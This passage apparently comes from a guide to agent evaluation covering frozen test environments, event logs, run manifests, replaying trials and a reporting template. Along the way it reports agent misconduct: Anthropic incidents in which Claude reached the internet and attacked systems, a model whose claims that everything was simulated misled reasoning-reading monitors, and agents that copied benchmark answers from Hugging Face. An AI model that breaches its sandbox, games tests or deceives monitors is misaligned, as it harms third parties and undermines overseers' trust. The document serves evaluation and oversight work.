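More trials on the same tasks cannot bring the margin in the last column below 7.2 points, so narrowing it further takes more tasks. Even this margin is probably too small, because benchmark authors choose tasks they can package and grade rather than drawing them at random from real work.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the difference between their scores can often be measured more precisely than either score. Evaluators can calculate the difference on each task and average the results. A task that is hard for both agents lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference.

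### The cost of freezing

Frozen tasks become outdated. A task pinned to an old library eventually tests skill with software that most people have replaced, and by then its solution has had years to spread online and into training data. Some benchmarks therefore add new problems, as LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, does in numbered versions. New problems keep the test unfamiliar, but they don't fix old tasks that have broken.

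A frozen environment is also less realistic. Chung and colleagues list what their websites leave out, including pages that load piece by piece, personalised recommendations, content that changes during a visit and connections to other companies' services. An agent that handles the frozen shop well might fail in a real one when a button moves as the page finishes loading. UniACE's experience with live pages suggests that such problems can matter a great deal, though its four comparisons can't show how much.

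A fixed seed also increases the risk, described earlier, that developers will fit a harness to the test's cases. If the customer database always comes from seed 7, the harness may handle only those 300 faulty addresses. Repeating the trials would not reveal the problem, since every trial uses the same customers.

As with the separate practice test, evaluators can publish some seeds for development and keep others secret for the final check. Some seeds may produce easier data than others, so evaluators should use several secret seeds and give every agent in a comparison the same ones. A large drop in score from the public seeds to the secret ones suggests that the developers have fitted the agent to the public data.

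For tasks that involve live services, a frozen environment is better for ranking agents or checking whether a new version has improved, because it keeps changes in the test from affecting the comparison. A company that wants to know whether an agent will handle next month's websites also needs some trials on current ones, run within the access controls described earlier. It should report those trials separately, with their dates.

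## What must be logged so that a result can be checked later?

Agents that run on another company's servers rarely repeat the same actions, so a new run cannot confirm an earlier score. Checking that score requires a record of the original trials. Each trial's event log lists, in chronological order, what the agent, the environment and the evaluation runner did. A run manifest records the versions, settings, limits and seeds used for the whole set of trials.

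### What goes into the event log

Many evaluators already keep transcripts, which AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes as including the task instruction, the agent's comments and its tool calls. Reading them is worthwhile. A review of 6,390 transcripts in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* turned up refusals and faulty tool use. But the model's messages and commands don't show whether the host ran out of memory or which outside addresses the container contacted, so an event log needs more:

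| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Task, trial number, attempt number, agent, and the manifest that applies |
| Time | Date and time of every event, from a clock outside the sandbox |
| Model calls | Full request and reply, tokens used, waiting time |
| Tool calls | Exact command, full result, error code |
| Network | Every attempted connection, its destination, and whether it succeeded |
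| Resources | Memory, processor and disk use of the container and the host |
| Retries | What failed, what restarted, and the number of the failed attempt |
| Stop | Why the trial ended, and which program ended it |
| Verifier | Its version, a digest of the files it graded, its full output and the verdict |

The trial number identifies a scheduled run, and the attempt number counts the tries at completing it. Logs from UK AISI's Inspect use different names. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) defines a "sample" as a task with a particular prompt and set-up, and an "epoch" as one attempt at it.

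Evaluators need to log both the agent's tool calls, which show what it tried, and the final state, which shows what changed. Banerjee and colleagues describe a trial in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to process a $15.50 payment and award the customer 155 loyalty points. It did so correctly, but when the simulated customer asked for more details, it ran the whole payment again. The checks on its actions and replies all passed, but the check on the final state failed because the customer had 310 points. The tool log contained two transaction numbers, which showed that the payment had run twice.

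### A trial that ran out of time

This invented log is from the customer-database task, with a one-hour limit and a dummy mail server. It omits most routine entries.

| Time | Recorded by | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:57:10 | Runner | Trial 57, attempt 1: the container fails to start |
| 09:00:00 | Runner | Trial 57, attempt 2 starts from the snapshot; all 12 forbidden test connections fail |
| 09:00:08 | Harness | Tool call 1: query for ten records; returns ten rows |
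| 09:17:45 | Gateway | Refuses a connection to a postcode website |
| 09:31:10 | Harness | Model call 52: no reply; three retries; reply arrives at 09:40:30 |
| 09:42:00 | Harness | Tool call 58: the agent starts its mailing script |
| 10:00:00 | Runner | Stops the agent at the time limit; peak memory 2.7 GB of 4 GB |
| 10:00:05 | Runner | Copies the final state, digest 9a3f |
| 10:00:50 | Verifier | Version 1.3 grades copy 9a3f: 50,000 correct records, 41,400 emails, no duplicates; fail |

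A results file might hold only "fail, 3,600 seconds". With the log, a reader can answer several further questions:

- **Did the evaluators rerun a trial they didn't like?** No. Attempt 1 broke before the agent's first command.
- **Was the agent too slow?** Probably not. It was sending about 2,300 emails a minute, so the last 8,600 needed about four more minutes, and the provider's silence had cost more than nine.
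- **Did the memory limit matter?** There is no sign of it, since the peak was well below 4 GB.
- **Could the agent have contacted a real system?** The test connections failed and the gateway refused the one request shown. The full gateway log would have to confirm that no other request got through.
- **Did the verifier grade what the agent left?** Yes, because the digests match.

Whether this trial should count as a failure depends on the rule the evaluators fixed beforehand, but a reader who prefers another rule can apply it to the log and recalculate the score.

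### When and where to write it

The runner should save each event as it happens. If it writes the log only at the end, the whole log is lost if the machine fails first. The missing logs will then be from the crashed trials, where the cause is hardest to establish.

The log, like the verdict, should be stored where the agent can't access it. The runner, the gateway and the harness can send their entries to a separate append-only store. If the evaluators publish a hash of each finished log, readers can detect later edits.

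Failed and retried attempts need the same logging as successful ones. If the record of attempt 2 overwrites that of attempt 1, nobody can tell whether the first attempt broke before the agent started or after it had given a wrong answer. Software can enforce this logging. *Pollard* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents and replaying their work that automatically rejects records with a missing final state.

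### Replaying a log and rerunning the agent

Evaluators replay a log by feeding the recorded actions into a fresh copy of the environment, without running the model, and checking that the same results follow. When they rerun the agent instead, the model generates new actions, which may differ from the recorded ones.

*PACE* (2026), a paper on security controls for agents that use tools, distinguishes replaying a run from calling the model again. Its replay uses the stored model replies as inputs and succeeds only if all the fields that should be identical are. A second mode calls the model again, and the paper labels the result a non-deterministic replication. *Pollard* likewise calls reruns on hosted models "new stochastic experiments".

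A replay can confirm that a score follows from the recorded actions, or expose a faulty verifier, as Chen's replay did with τ-bench. It cannot show how the agent would behave if it were run again. Anthropic's experiments on its incident transcripts could provide some evidence of that, because they were reruns from a chosen point.

Even a replay can be hard to carry out. For *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for workplace agents, an AI system that had not helped build the benchmark started from a clean container and replayed 108 reference trajectories from six tasks. All 108 matched the stored scores and tool-call counts. But the first package could not be installed as supplied, because part of its version history was missing, and the AI system recorded 11 obstacles. The benchmark's developers arranged this test, so it is weaker evidence than a replay by outsiders, but it shows why evaluators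 should try a package on a clean machine before they publish it.

### What the manifest adds

Banerjee and colleagues keep manifests for CRM-Agent-Bench, their benchmark of customer-record tasks. The manifests and the trace files for each task retain:

- the versions of the benchmark and its data, and the locations of the task and configuration files
- the model, its provider and its sampling settings, such as temperature
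- the limits, which were 30 turns, 240 seconds per agent step and 1,200 seconds per task in the main runs
- the settings of the language models that play the customer and grade the replies

The paper distinguishes these recorded settings from the planned ones, and the archive shows which fields are missing. Readers need the recorded settings to interpret individual trials correctly. For example, the agent that tried an invented PIN 18 times ran under an earlier limit of 600 seconds, so a reader who assumed the published limit of 1,200 seconds would misjudge its timeout.

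A model's name doesn't identify it reliably either. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report that some providers replace a model without changing its name or telling anyone. Services that resell access to many models may also supply differently compressed versions under one name. Evaluators should therefore record the dates of the run and any version code that the provider returns.

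Random seeds must also be logged. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in the game Minecraft, stores one seed for the game world and another for the agent. Its numerical seed fields control the randomness, while a label such as "seed0" only names a record. If the user doesn't choose a seed, *Minari* (2026), a library for sharing recordings of trained agents, generates one and saves it with the recording.

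*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader "minimal reproducible evaluation package". It combines locked versions, logs detailed enough for replay, a classification of failures, statistics on both average and extreme outcomes, and the conditions under which the result holds. CRM-Agent-Bench already covers much of this with its manifests, traces and failure counts. The proposal is a useful checklist but not an adopted standard, and it comes from a survey that has not been peer reviewed.

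The CRM-Agent-Bench list has no entry for network access. A benchmark whose customers and records are all simulated may not need one, but Anthropic's experience suggests that most others do.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 trials and found three of the four incidents. Anthropic first had to identify the trials in which Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were many of them and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

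In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found that the search had missed a set of trials that also had internet access. One of them contained the fourth incident, which happened in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including transcripts from many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and sub-agents (agents to which a main agent delegates work). A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

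Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so during the review it could reconstruct attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. But it had no reliable way to tell which transcripts to read, and its first search missed the January attack even though the evidence was already in storage.

The wider search is more convincing, but finding four known incidents again is a weak test of it. If the scan is equally likely to catch each incident, finding all four is compatible with a chance as low as 47% per incident (the fourth root of 0.05, at 95% confidence). Anthropic also knew about all four before it ran the scan.

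An inventory would have made the first search much simpler. It needs a row for every attempt, including those that contractors run. Each row should give the location of the log, the network access the evaluators intended, and the access they measured from inside the sandbox. The measurement is essential because Anthropic had intended all the harmful trials to run without internet access, so every one of them would have looked safe in a list of intended settings. Anthropic also says that it and Irregular could have reviewed their network logs more thoroughly. Those logs record connections regardless of the intended settings.

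The inventory also gives the denominator for any rate of harm. Anthropic's original figure of six harmful trials in 141,006 left out the set of trials that the search had missed, including the January trial.

### What readers found in shared logs

Anthropic was looking for one kind of event, but logs can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for, as they did for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They published all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, and used language models to help inspect the logs from four benchmarks.

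Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face and looked up the answer. Others used the wrong credit card when booking flights. On AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, the prompt told agents not to guess, and some models then withheld answers even though they had found the right information. A pass rate would not show any of this, since a copied answer counts as a pass and a withheld one looks like a lack of ability.

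The inspection also changed the leaderboard. The researchers removed one agent harness for τ-bench from their analysis because a data leak had invalidated its results. They found the leak only after paying for the trials. Reading a few logs from a small pilot run might have saved much of the money.

### Reading transcripts with millions of tokens

In October 2026, AISI introduced Transect, a free tool for following an agent's work through transcripts too long for a person to read in full. AISI built it with Meridian Labs.

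The evaluators first describe the task and define the activities they want to find, such as planning an experiment or fixing an error. Transect places the run on a timeline with one step for each output from the agent. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use or messages from a human operator. Judged scanners use language models to label what the agent was doing. The final report shows these facts and labels on the same timeline. Each label links to the passage it describes so that a reviewer can check it.

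Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write it up. The run used almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work delegated to sub-agents, so a reviewer who read only the main agent's transcript would have missed most of the work. According to the labels, the agents mainly handled practical operations and wrote the paper, and did little sustained work on forming hypotheses.

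One run shows how the tool works but not how accurate its labels are. The tool labels sub-agents based on the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. Its timeline counts outputs instead of minutes, so evaluators still need timestamps to explain a timeout.

### Costs and objections

Full logs can expose private data. A transcript of the customer mailing could contain 50,000 addresses, and a transcript of a real break-in may contain the victim's passwords. UK AISI suggests removing personal data when evaluators organise their transcripts for analysis. Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript in full and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations, though it agreed to give METR wide access. *Pollard* keeps its raw records private but publishes their digests. An auditor who later gets access can confirm that the files are the originals, but everyone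 else has to trust the auditor.

Published logs can also leak test answers. A successful transcript is often a worked solution, and the agents that looked up their benchmark on Hugging Face show that some agents will use a solution they find. Evaluators can give auditors immediate access and delay public release until they retire the tasks. If a benchmark stays in use for years, outsiders may wait a long time to check a score.

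Storage is a smaller problem for text. At about four characters per token, the leaderboard's 2.5 billion tokens take up roughly 10 GB, and storing them costs very little compared with the $40,000 spent on the trials. Screen recordings and copies of whole machines are much larger. If an environment always responds the same way to the same actions, evaluators can store only the starting state and the actions and recreate the rest, a method that *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2022) calls "minimal traces". This saves space but requires the same software later. *Minari* notes that different versions of a physics simulator can produce different results from the same agent.

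Logs may omit the model's reasoning, because some providers return only a summary of it, or nothing. The log should state which of these the provider returned, but evaluators can manage without the full text if they have the actions and network connections. Reasoning can also mislead the reader. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, those that read the model's reasoning would have missed the malicious package, because they treated Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated as true.

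Automated readers also make ordinary mistakes. In the trial with the duplicate payment, the agent told the customer that it had invented its earlier results, which were in fact correct, but the language model that graded the conversation reported no contradiction. Evaluators can check whether labels are consistent by asking several models, or one model several times, but consistent labels can still be wrong, as Pilditch and colleagues note. Rerunning the models may also change the labels, so evaluators should store the original labels with the settings that produced them.

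A joint paper to which NIST and UK AISI contributed recommends testing and revising a transcript scanner in repeated rounds. Evaluators could label a random sample of transcripts by hand, add some with planted violations, and publish how many violations the scanner missed. The sample should include transcripts the scanner did not flag, because checking only flagged transcripts can't show what it missed.

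### A reporting template

Most readers will never open the logs, so the published result needs a usable summary. The example below follows the 200 customer-database trials from first attempts through reruns, with invented settings and findings. The entry for boundary breaches should state how the evaluators searched for them, because "none known" can be true even if breaches occurred. Before its July review, Anthropic could truthfully have reported "none known" for all its cyber evaluations.

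| Item | What to report | Database example |
|---|---|---|
| Trials scheduled | Tasks, and trials per task | 1 task, 200 trials |
| Result | Passes divided by scheduled trials, with the upper bound | 106/200 = 53.0%; upper bound 53.5% |
| Endings, first attempts | A count for every ending | 90 passes, 40 wrong answers, 34 timeouts (4 passed), 12 agent-caused crashes, 24 infrastructure failures |
| Endings, final | The same counts after reruns and regrading | 102 passes, 49 wrong answers, 36 timeouts (4 passed), 12 agent-caused crashes, 1 infrastructure failure |
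| Retries | The rule, the number and the reasons | 22 reruns after infrastructure failures, at most two per trial; 3 trials regraded |
| Limits | Time and how the runner measures it, memory, processors, tokens, steps | One hour of clock time, 4 GB, two cores, no token or step limit |
| Versions | Model and dates, harness, runner, task, verifier, seeds | In the manifest, published with its digest |
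| Network access | Intended and measured | None intended; none measured at the start of any trial that ran |
| Boundary breaches | Contact with outside systems, tampering with the final check, and the search method | None found in the gateway logs of all 222 attempts or the transcripts of all 106 passes |
| Logs | What the evaluators kept, and who can read it | All attempts; auditors now, the public when the task retires |
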